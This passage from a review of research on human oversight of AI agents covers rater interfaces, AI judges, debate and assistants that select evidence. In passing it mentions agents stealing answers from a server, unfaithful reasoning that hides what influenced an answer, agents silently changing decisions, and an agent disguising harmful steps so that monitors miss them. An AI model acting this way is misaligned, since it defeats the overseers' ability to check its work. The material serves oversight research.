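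### Three studies of people checking a web agent

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. They all knew how agents work, and they could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or ask the agent to try again. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the tuna recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

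In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the researchers generously accepted the agent's choice of day unless the participant had asked for something else.

This study shows that people can miss serious errors even when they have the full trace. Many participants looked mainly at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. Everyone used the same display, so the study doesn't show that a shorter record would have worked better.

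The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each display, and they could always consult the full trace. Two of the three answers were wrong.

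| Display | Correct verdicts, all answers | Correct verdicts, wrong answers | Correct verdicts, right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 63% | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 77% | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the list of requirements, but they spent a third longer on it. They also went back to the original trace eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The list may therefore have helped partly because it led people back to the full record.

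These differences could also come from the tasks, because each display had its own set and some errors may have been easier to spot. The numbers are also small, and the gap between the flowchart and the citations is two judgements out of about 35.

For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in one interface. It kept the full trace and added the requirements, each marked as met, unmet or unknown, along with the assumptions and links to the evidence for each item. Twelve new participants from a large technology company judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new interface for the other four. They aimed to spend no more than five minutes on each answer.

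The table gives each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

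Participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The published figures imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because nobody using the new interface rejected a right answer, which had happened twice with the ordinary trace.

With so few participants, even the larger effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes it. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

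The researchers wrote the requirements and marked the evidence by hand, following the agent's account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. A selected record can only be as good as the information it draws on, and software that selected the evidence automatically might add more mistakes.

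### A sensible process can lead to a wrong answer

In the second study, people who approved a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's method. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others were reassured because the display showed some evidence for everything they could think of. In the third study, participants tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the aquarium sum would not reveal the error, because the sum is correct for the price the agent made up.

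A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers usually have one too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If a screenshot of the official youth price exists for 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

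Still, reviewers need to see some of the agent's process. Some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step, such as checking whether the author of a review had a child. Others felt lost when the list of requirements separated the evidence from the order of events.

### When a diagram reveals the error

A diagram of the process helped more in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks. In some reviews, they had only a chat window with a list of completed steps and the agent's output. In others, they could also open a graph showing how data passed from one step to the next, and click on any step to see its input and output. They reached the correct verdict in 15 of 23 reviews with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

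| Error | Correct verdicts, chat only | Correct verdicts, with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant news articles sent to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never copied to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews added again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Job applicant's fictional home town accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

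The graph helped most with errors that changed its shape. One participant noticed the missing books because the graph had two branches where there should have been three. But a fictional town in a CV doesn't show up in a diagram of data flow. The aquarium estimate would probably be just as hard to spot in a flowchart, where it could look like an ordinary step called "find prices".

The two studies also made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared the graph with very little information about the process, whereas everyone in the flowchart study could open the full trace. Every task in Wu and colleagues' study contained an error, so a graph that merely made people more suspicious would have improved their scores. The study couldn't measure how often the graph would lead people to reject good work.

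People did best when they compared one source with another, for example by checking the instructions against the finished spreadsheet. Of the 23 reviews that included such a comparison, 17 were correct. Only 1 of the 10 reviews based solely on the output was correct, and both reviews based solely on the graph were wrong. This doesn't prove that comparing sources led to better verdicts, since careful people may be more likely to do it.

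In two of the four tasks, the mistake was in the instructions to the agent. The books went missing because the prompt left out the third sheet. A list of requirements based on that prompt would have left it out too, so a rater could have ticked every item even though the books were missing. The list has to be based on what the user wanted, which the trace may not contain.

### Checking steps as well as results

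Many tests of computer-using agents check only the outcome. OSWorld, a widely used one, compares the files an agent produces with reference files. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides too much. If a task has nine stages and produces no finished file until the end, an agent scores zero whether it fails at the first stage or the ninth. An agent can also get the right result by unacceptable means, such as breaking into a server to steal the answers.

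Their alternative divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step an agent takes, annotators record which subgoal it serves, whether that subgoal is possible, and whether the step advances or completes it. This lets them find behaviour they would miss if they checked only the final files. Claude Opus 5, for example, sometimes completed every subgoal but also took more than 50 steps unrelated to any of them.

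A good result can be even more misleading when judging safety. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". The account has several saved cards, and nobody has told the agent who the product leads are. If the agent guesses correctly, the booking will look fine, but the test still marks the guess as unsafe because the agent should have asked before spending the money. Across 13 models, agents acted safely in only about 7% of tasks with this kind of ambiguity.

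This doesn't contradict the finding that attention to the process makes people too trusting, because the participants who trusted a "reasonable" process were relying on a general impression. In these two tests, reviewers instead compare particular steps with a written standard. A reviewer whose standard is "the agent must ask which card to use" has to look for that question in the record, however sensible everything else appears.

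### Why trained annotators agree so often

Trained annotators agree far more often than one might expect from the Magentic-UI results. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged 931 attempts by agents to carry out tasks on a phone. Two to four students judged each attempt, using a video, screenshots, the list of actions and the agent's stated reasoning. They settled disagreements by discussion afterwards.

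Chen and colleagues gave two annotators the complete records of 216 attempts, along with safety criteria written for each case. The annotators agreed on all but six attempts. The annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* had a degree and at least six months' experience of similar work, and had to pass tests in English, Linux and the labelling method. A more experienced reviewer labelled each task independently, then compared answers with the annotator.

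| Study | Reviewers | Standard they applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers, about 5 minutes per task | Whether the answer was correct | 73% to 77% accuracy |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 9 graduate students | Whether the agent succeeded | 88.4% agreement |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 annotators | Safety criteria for each case | 97.2% agreement |
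| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Trained annotators and reviewers, 5 to 20 hours per task | Written subgoals | 0.85 to 0.99 agreement, corrected for chance |

The first row measures accuracy and the others measure agreement, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. If the phone annotators made mistakes independently, 88.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 94% of the time, because 0.94² + 0.06² is roughly 0.89. But annotators may make the same mistakes, as the three participants who overlooked the estimated aquarium price did.

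Even so, part of the gap is probably real. The record alone is unlikely to explain it, since the phone annotators saw much the same kinds of evidence as the people who used Magentic-UI. Expertise could matter, although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had experience with agents and lacked only training and practice in checking an agent's work. They also had far less time, 5 minutes compared with a minimum of 5 hours for the *OSWorld-Pro* annotators, but those annotators spent much of that time on the extra work of labelling every step.

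The criteria may explain some of the agreement, partly because whoever wrote them had already decided the hardest question, which is what the agent should have done. If the criteria say that the agent must ask before booking, annotators only have to check whether it asked.

The agreement figures in *OSWorld-Pro* also suggest that a clear question helps annotators agree. The same people, working from the same records, reached 0.99 on which subgoal a step served, but only 0.85 on whether the subgoal was possible and 0.87 on whether the step made progress. The last two questions leave more room for interpretation. If an agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist or may be hidden in a submenu. If it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, annotators may reasonably disagree about whether that is progress.

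The tasks also differed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues favoured questions that nobody could check from a single screenshot, which made their reviewers' job harder. To separate these explanations, researchers could give people the same traces, with known right answers, and vary the criteria, training and time allowed separately.

### Silent choices and missing reasons

Agents make many decisions that their users never asked for and may not notice. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who give agents long research tasks. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another saw an agent drop promising hypotheses for no visible reason. Agents make such decisions even when they follow the agreed plan, because a plan leaves many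 choices open.

The record may already contain the information but make it too hard to find. In a second study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs in which an agent had worked on their own research questions. A run lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. The study compared two displays. Both included the complete transcript, with the options the agent had rejected or put off, and one also drew these options as branches of a tree.

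Participants rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with the tree and 3.8 without it. Several used the rejected branches as ideas for what to investigate next. However, the ratings are participants' own opinions of how well they understood, and Suh and colleagues did not count the errors participants found. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study shows that people can become more confident without catching more mistakes.

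Spreadsheets hide decisions because a cell displays a number and not the formula behind it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use an agent that worked in steps and described each step. The descriptions often didn't explain why the agent had chosen one option over another. Four of the eight also complained that they couldn't see the logic behind the new values without clicking on individual cells.

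The researchers then built an agent that pauses after each important change, explains it and displays the formula. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an ordinary one. With the new agent, they met 53% of the task's requirements and noticed an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 50% and 1.75 with the ordinary one. They could explain in more detail what the new agent had done, and they trusted it more. One participant said this trust made thorough checking feel less necessary.

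Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in an agent's decisions instead of reviewing them afterwards. Their experiment can't show how much the reasons and formulas helped on their own, because participants could also correct the new agent at every step. Success rates were also nearly equal, so it is hard to argue that better understanding led to better spreadsheets.

Software developers describe a similar gap. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood coding agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure how the agents made decisions or used data.

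### Showing or hiding the agent's reasoning

An obvious way to give people reasons is to show them the reasoning the model writes while it works. A direct test would give reviewers the same trace with and without this text, then count the errors they catch and the good answers they reject. The closest experiments each differ from that test in an important way.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested judges with and without the agent's reasoning, but the judges were language models. When they saw three screenshots from each phone task, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and did not change another model's accuracy. GPT-5-mini reached 90.8% with 48 smaller screenshots and no reasoning, so the extra screenshots helped it at least as much as the reasoning did. Human reviewers might respond differently, since 48 screenshots take a person much longer to examine.

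In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested people, but always showed them the reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and inserted an error into the rest, then asked participants whether what they had read contained a factual or logical error.

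| Flaw in the reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers were worst at noticing omissions, which Park and colleagues found were also the most common flaw in reasoning that models produced without any tampering. Confident wording reduced the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39% but hardly changed how much people trusted the model. Moral questions have less certain answers than factual ones, such as the price of an aquarium ticket, so the exact rates may not carry over to agents. But an agent's failure to report a choice is also an omission, which may be why people so often discover such choices by accident.

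Reviewers can't detect some omissions from the text alone. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, added hints to questions and checked whether 11 models mentioned them in their reasoning. In more than 9,000 tests, the models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, though they acknowledged them when asked directly. Telling the models to report hints made them do so, but it also led them to report hints that didn't exist and made their answers less accurate. A reviewer could read such reasoning closely, find no fault in it, and still not know what had influenced the answer.

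In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons. They believe that step-by-step text makes a model seem like a thinking expert, and that people then defer to it on matters beyond its competence. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and mainly concerns people who use a model's answers, such as doctors and patients.

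The balance may differ for people whose job is to find faults. In the Claude Mythos case described earlier, the model's stated reasoning revealed the fault. A reviewer who saw only the actions would have seen ordinary, imperfect work. Reasoning that admits a fault is much more informative than reasoning that reports none, because a flawed answer can easily come with an explanation that mentions no flaw.

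## Designing oversight around what raters know

Extra information takes up a rater's time, so a developer has to choose which gaps to fill. The table lists the six gaps described so far, with a remedy for each.

| Gap in the rater's knowledge | Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation unclear | A longer clip, or practice at the task beforehand | Fewer comparisons per hour | Weak for people, because most tests of length used simulated raters |
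| Aftermath unseen | Show what followed, or many simulated outcomes if luck matters | Building the simulation; raters may reward luck | Fairly good for shopping advice, untested for video clips |
| Ability misjudged | Recent clips of the agent and a note of its lasting limits | Answers go out of date as the agent improves | Weak: beliefs shift choices, but nobody has shown that they become more accurate |
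| Events hidden | Add logs, screenshots or sensor readings | Reading time; people still overlook errors | Strong in theory, mixed in tests with people |
| User's needs unknown | Ask the user, or attach the request and relevant facts | Time and privacy; invented facts impose their writer's view | Strong that context can reverse a choice, weak on how often it does |
| Intention unknown | Test the agent in other situations, and use the result to decide what to fix | Extra tests; the agent's own account may be false | Weak: most studies measured blame or trust |

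A short trial on pairs with known right answers can show which remedy corrects the most answers for the time it takes. Suppose a note about the user takes 4 seconds to read and corrects 1 answer in 50, while a longer clip takes 8 extra seconds and corrects 1 in 10. Raters then spend 200 extra seconds per corrected answer with the note and 80 with the clip. A note that applies to every pair, such as one about a car's turning circle, takes much less time because raters read it only once.

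### Pointing out details in a video

Raters can also miss things that are on the screen. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare videos of a robot arm moving a can between tables. One person didn't notice the can bump the table. Another thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, then changed his mind when he saw that the robot could still pick it up.

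The researchers built a labelling system that calculates 11 features of each attempt, including collisions, speed, path length and power use. Buttons under the videos mark keyframes, which are important moments such as a collision or the release of the can. Clicking a button replays that moment, in both videos if both include it. A small chart shows how each attempt's most unusual feature compares with the average.

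The system also reorders the pairs to begin with very different attempts, so that raters see the range of behaviour before they settle on their criteria. After every batch it repeats an earlier pair, then praises raters who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

In the main study, 21 people used this system and 21 used an ordinary display with two videos. Each person judged 105 pairs, plus 10 repeats.

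| Measure | Ordinary display | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Ease of setting criteria (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

All the differences except the one in confidence were statistically significant. Of the 21 people with the ordinary display, 18 had neglected power use and 14 had neglected the force of contact, neither of which is visible on video. The new system gives raters an estimate of power use based on how far the joints turn.

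The gain in consistency roughly offsets the extra time. If raters choose between two options and make independent mistakes, 79% consistency means that each answer is right about 88% of the time, and 89% means about 94%. Each answer then carries about 0.47 bits of information with the ordinary display and 0.68 with the new one, or 43% more for 39% more time. But raters can be consistently wrong, and Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers to check for this.

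The study also can't show which change helped, since the new group had the buttons, the charts, the new order and the messages about consistency all at once. The display may influence what people value, so a rater who would have ignored power use may give it weight because a chart draws attention to it. The charts pick out unusual features, so they won't highlight a fault that most attempts share.

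### "Cannot tell" and longer views

Christiano and colleagues told raters judging video game play to avoid answering "can't tell". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave fact-checkers a similar option, also asked them to avoid it, and counted it as wrong. That is reasonable for measuring how often people reach a correct verdict, but it can damage training data.

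Suppose a rater understands 70 of 100 pairs and judges 95% of those correctly, but can only guess at the other 30. If the rater must always choose, 81.5% of the 100 answers in the database will be right, but the guesses won't be marked. Together, the answers carry about 31 bits of information. If the rater can skip the 30 confusing pairs, the remaining 70 answers carry about 50 bits.

Raters need separate buttons for "tie" and "cannot tell", because a judgement that two segments are equally good is useful training data, while "cannot tell" means only that the rater is missing something needed to judge. The interface could let raters report what is missing. If the clip is too short, the rater could open the seconds before or after it. If the task is unfamiliar, the software could send the pair to another rater. Discarding "cannot tell" answers is risky when raters give them mostly for complicated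 behaviour, because the reward model will then learn little about that behaviour.

Letting raters request a longer view takes much less time than showing everyone longer clips. If raters need 10 more seconds for one pair in five, that adds an average of 2 seconds per pair. The translation display used a similar idea by keeping the whole document on screen while people judged single sentences, but none of the studies discussed here tested the idea with videos of agents.

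This method's weakness is that raters ask to see more only when they suspect they need it, and a clip that ends just before a crash may look clear. A developer could check for this by choosing a tenth of the pairs at random, showing the longer view after the rater has answered, and counting how many answers change.

### Recording what each rater saw

Once raters can see different amounts of information, the database needs to record what each rater saw. This includes the start and end of the clip, any extra footage or logs the rater opened, the notes provided, the version of the agent and any verdict from an AI judge.

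Suppose car A earns 3 points during a clip and then loses 10 in a crash, while car B earns 1 point and then nothing. A rater who sees only the clip prefers A, by 3 to 1, but a rater who also watches the next few seconds prefers B, by 1 to −7. If software interprets both answers as being about the same footage, they will contradict each other. If it has a record of what each rater saw, it can add up the rewards over that footage, and one reward function will explain both answers.

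The methods for modelling a rater's beliefs need the same record. But it covers only what the rater could have noticed, since a person may open a screenshot and miss the error in it.

### Comparing people with AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI judges to reduce human checking, and they test those judges against human raters. If the raters can see a database and the AI judge sees only the conversation, they may disagree because they saw different evidence rather than because either judged poorly.

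In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they tested agents that use software tools and pictures to carry out a user's requests. Three experts judged 100 attempts without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, including its instructions, the criteria for success and a list of the changes the agent had made to the database.

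Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of attempts on average, and the AI judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 86%. It was strict, passing only 2 of the 56 attempts the experts failed but failing 12 of the 44 they passed. Another AI judge agreed with the majority on 87% of attempts but passed 10 of the 56 failures. A developer who most wants to avoid approving bad work should therefore look at the two kinds of error separately.

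Equal information makes the comparison fair, but the information may still be insufficient. If the criteria leave out something the user wanted, the human raters and the AI judge may agree on a wrong verdict. To check for this, a developer could give another group of raters a fuller record and see how many verdicts differ.

### Showing annotators an AI judge's verdicts

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave human raters more information than they gave the AI judges. The judges reviewed agents' work in customer service and data analysis one step at a time and saw only what had happened up to that step, as they would when monitoring an agent at work. Three experienced data scientists then assessed each of the 1,131 steps that a judge had flagged as an error, using the complete records and the judges' comments.

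The annotators judged 49% of the flags completely correct. Another 26% pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 25% should not have been raised. When one model reasoned for longer, 16% of its flags were wrong, compared with 41% when it reasoned briefly. Some flags may have looked worse than they were because the annotators knew what happened next.

The flags show annotators where to look, and the written comments show when a judge has found a real error for the wrong reason. Annotators took about 20 minutes per record for customer service and 30 for data analysis. Pisupati and colleagues contrast this with annotation from scratch, which takes about two hours per attempt on a well-known set of programming tasks. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show how much time the flags saved.

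The annotators assessed only flagged steps, so the data don't show how many errors the judges missed. A developer could estimate this by also giving annotators a random sample of unflagged steps. If they find errors in 2 of 50, then probably around 40 in every 1,000 unflagged steps contain errors, though with so small a sample the true number could be much higher or lower.

Seeing a verdict first may also influence the annotator's own verdict. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made the scores more alike, but four people are too few to tell. To measure the effect, the developer could have annotators record their own verdict on some of the work before the flags appear.

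### When an assistant chooses what people read

An agent that works for a day may leave a record too long for anybody to read. Scalable oversight often relies on an AI assistant to select, summarise or criticise such material, so what the rater knows depends on the assistant as well as the agent. For example, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels the parts of a record by type of action, such as planning or evaluating, and summarises each stretch of work. The labels could help a reviewer find where an agent checked its results, but they don't show whether the check was any good.

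Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what such an assistant should show. Their evaluation used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Using human verdicts for these sentences, about 15% of the total, and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

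The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. When the fact-checker was right, people who saw its search results and quotations from web pages were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% and 61.5%). Adding its reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, because the verdicts encouraged them to agree with it instead of judging for themselves.

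Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the human verdicts were based on this evidence, compared with 89.3% when raters worked unaided. The difference may overstate the benefit of the evidence, because the unaided figure came from an earlier round, when the raters had less practice. In a later round, unaided raters reached 90.3% in the same arrangement, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer should therefore keep testing an assistant as its users gain experience.

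### Debates and critiques

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the early experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a passage they couldn't fully read. In later experiments, where the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge, debate worked better than advice from a single AI. Those studies tested whether arguments can make up for a missing text, which is a different problem from the one facing an overseer who has the text but lacks the expertise to assess it.

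Two newer studies looked at people with mistaken beliefs about a subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19; half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. In both studies, people chose an answer before and after reading the AI arguments. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

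| Study | Type of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but final accuracy in the second was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

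The single adviser in these experiments is a weak baseline to compare debate with, because a person who always trusts it will be right only half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49.3% of people who began with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued against it. A real assistant would usually be right, so trusting it would work much better.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested that harder case with 192 people and a model that was right on 75% of questions. After questioning the model, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Showing them arguments for both sides beforehand didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. The models are old, but the study sets a useful standard by which a person with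 an assistant should do better than the assistant alone.

Debate was no better than working unaided in Jain and colleagues' study, where people could search the web and saw only one round of argument. It also doesn't reliably help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Developers can't assume that a method that works for people will also work for AI judges.

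*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people judged answers more effectively by assessing a critique of a critique than by assessing the answer directly, with similar time and effort. Raters using this method judge an argument about the answer, so they can miss a fault that no critic mentions.

### When selection helps and when it moves the problem

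Selecting steps for reviewers helps most when they would otherwise read very little. Suppose one step in a record of 2,000 is harmful, and a reviewer who reads it will recognise it 90% of the time. If the reviewer has time for only 200 random steps, the chance of catching it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. An assistant that picks 20 steps and includes the harmful one 70% of the time raises this to 63%. But if the agent learns to make harmful steps look routine, and the assistant then includes them only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 4.5%, half that of the random sample.

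A summary can also introduce errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in systems that write research reports. In one system, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents contained mistakes, compared with 62.0% of the summaries that combined several documents. A person who reads only a combined summary is therefore probably relying on a text that contains a mistake.

Quotations are safer because software can check that they match the source, although it can't tell whether the assistant left out a more important passage. An assistant is therefore most useful when people can trace each item to the full record and also check some material it did not choose. The lists of requirements in the previous section need the same safeguard. The assistant should also have different blind spots from the agent, or it will tend to leave out the errors people need to see.

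Even a good assistant may become inadequate as agents get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four kinds of oversight game in which success rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. Developers would need to repeat their tests with each new agent, using errors whose locations they know.

### An experiment to separate the factors

Existing studies usually vary one kind of information, or several at once, and few go on to train an agent. A better experiment would vary clip length, context and knowledge of the agent independently. A delivery van game would suit this because a program can calculate the right answers. Clips could last 2 or 10 seconds, raters could be told or not told whether the parcel is urgent or fragile, and they could be told or not told how often the van skids, which makes eight groups.

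Every rater would have 30 minutes, including time to read any notes, so that extra information reduces the number of comparisons as it would in practice. The pairs should include some where the extra footage changes the right answer, some where the customer's needs do, some where the skid rate does and some where none of these do. Any loss of accuracy on the last group would show that the extra information distracted raters. The right answer should be the choice with the better expected result for a van that skids at the true rate, so that raters gain nothing by rewarding luck.

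Suppose raters' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting it is:

people per condition = 16 × (10 / 5)² = 64

Each factor divides the participants in half, so 128 people, or 16 per group, are enough to test all three. Testing whether two factors interact, for instance whether the skid rate helps more with long clips, takes about four times as many people, or 512, for an effect of the same size. An extra group could receive a false skid rate, to show whether accurate information helps or whether any warning makes people cautious.

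The researchers would then train policies on each group's answers and measure how well the van delivers parcels. They could divide each group into several panels and train a few policies on each panel's labels, because with only one policy per group, a difference could come from a few unusual raters or from chance in training. They should also fit the reward models with and without the notes, since good answers may appear contradictory when a model's input doesn't include whether a parcel is fragile.

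A similar experiment could test how people review finished work, measuring the accuracy of their verdicts instead of training a policy. This requires known right answers, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes one way to obtain them. The team put 36 errors into a paper written by an agent and asked machine-learning researchers, some of whom had help from an AI auditor, to find them within an hour. Others could use the same method while varying the length of the record, what reviewers are told about the paper's purpose, and what they know about the agent's usual mistakes.
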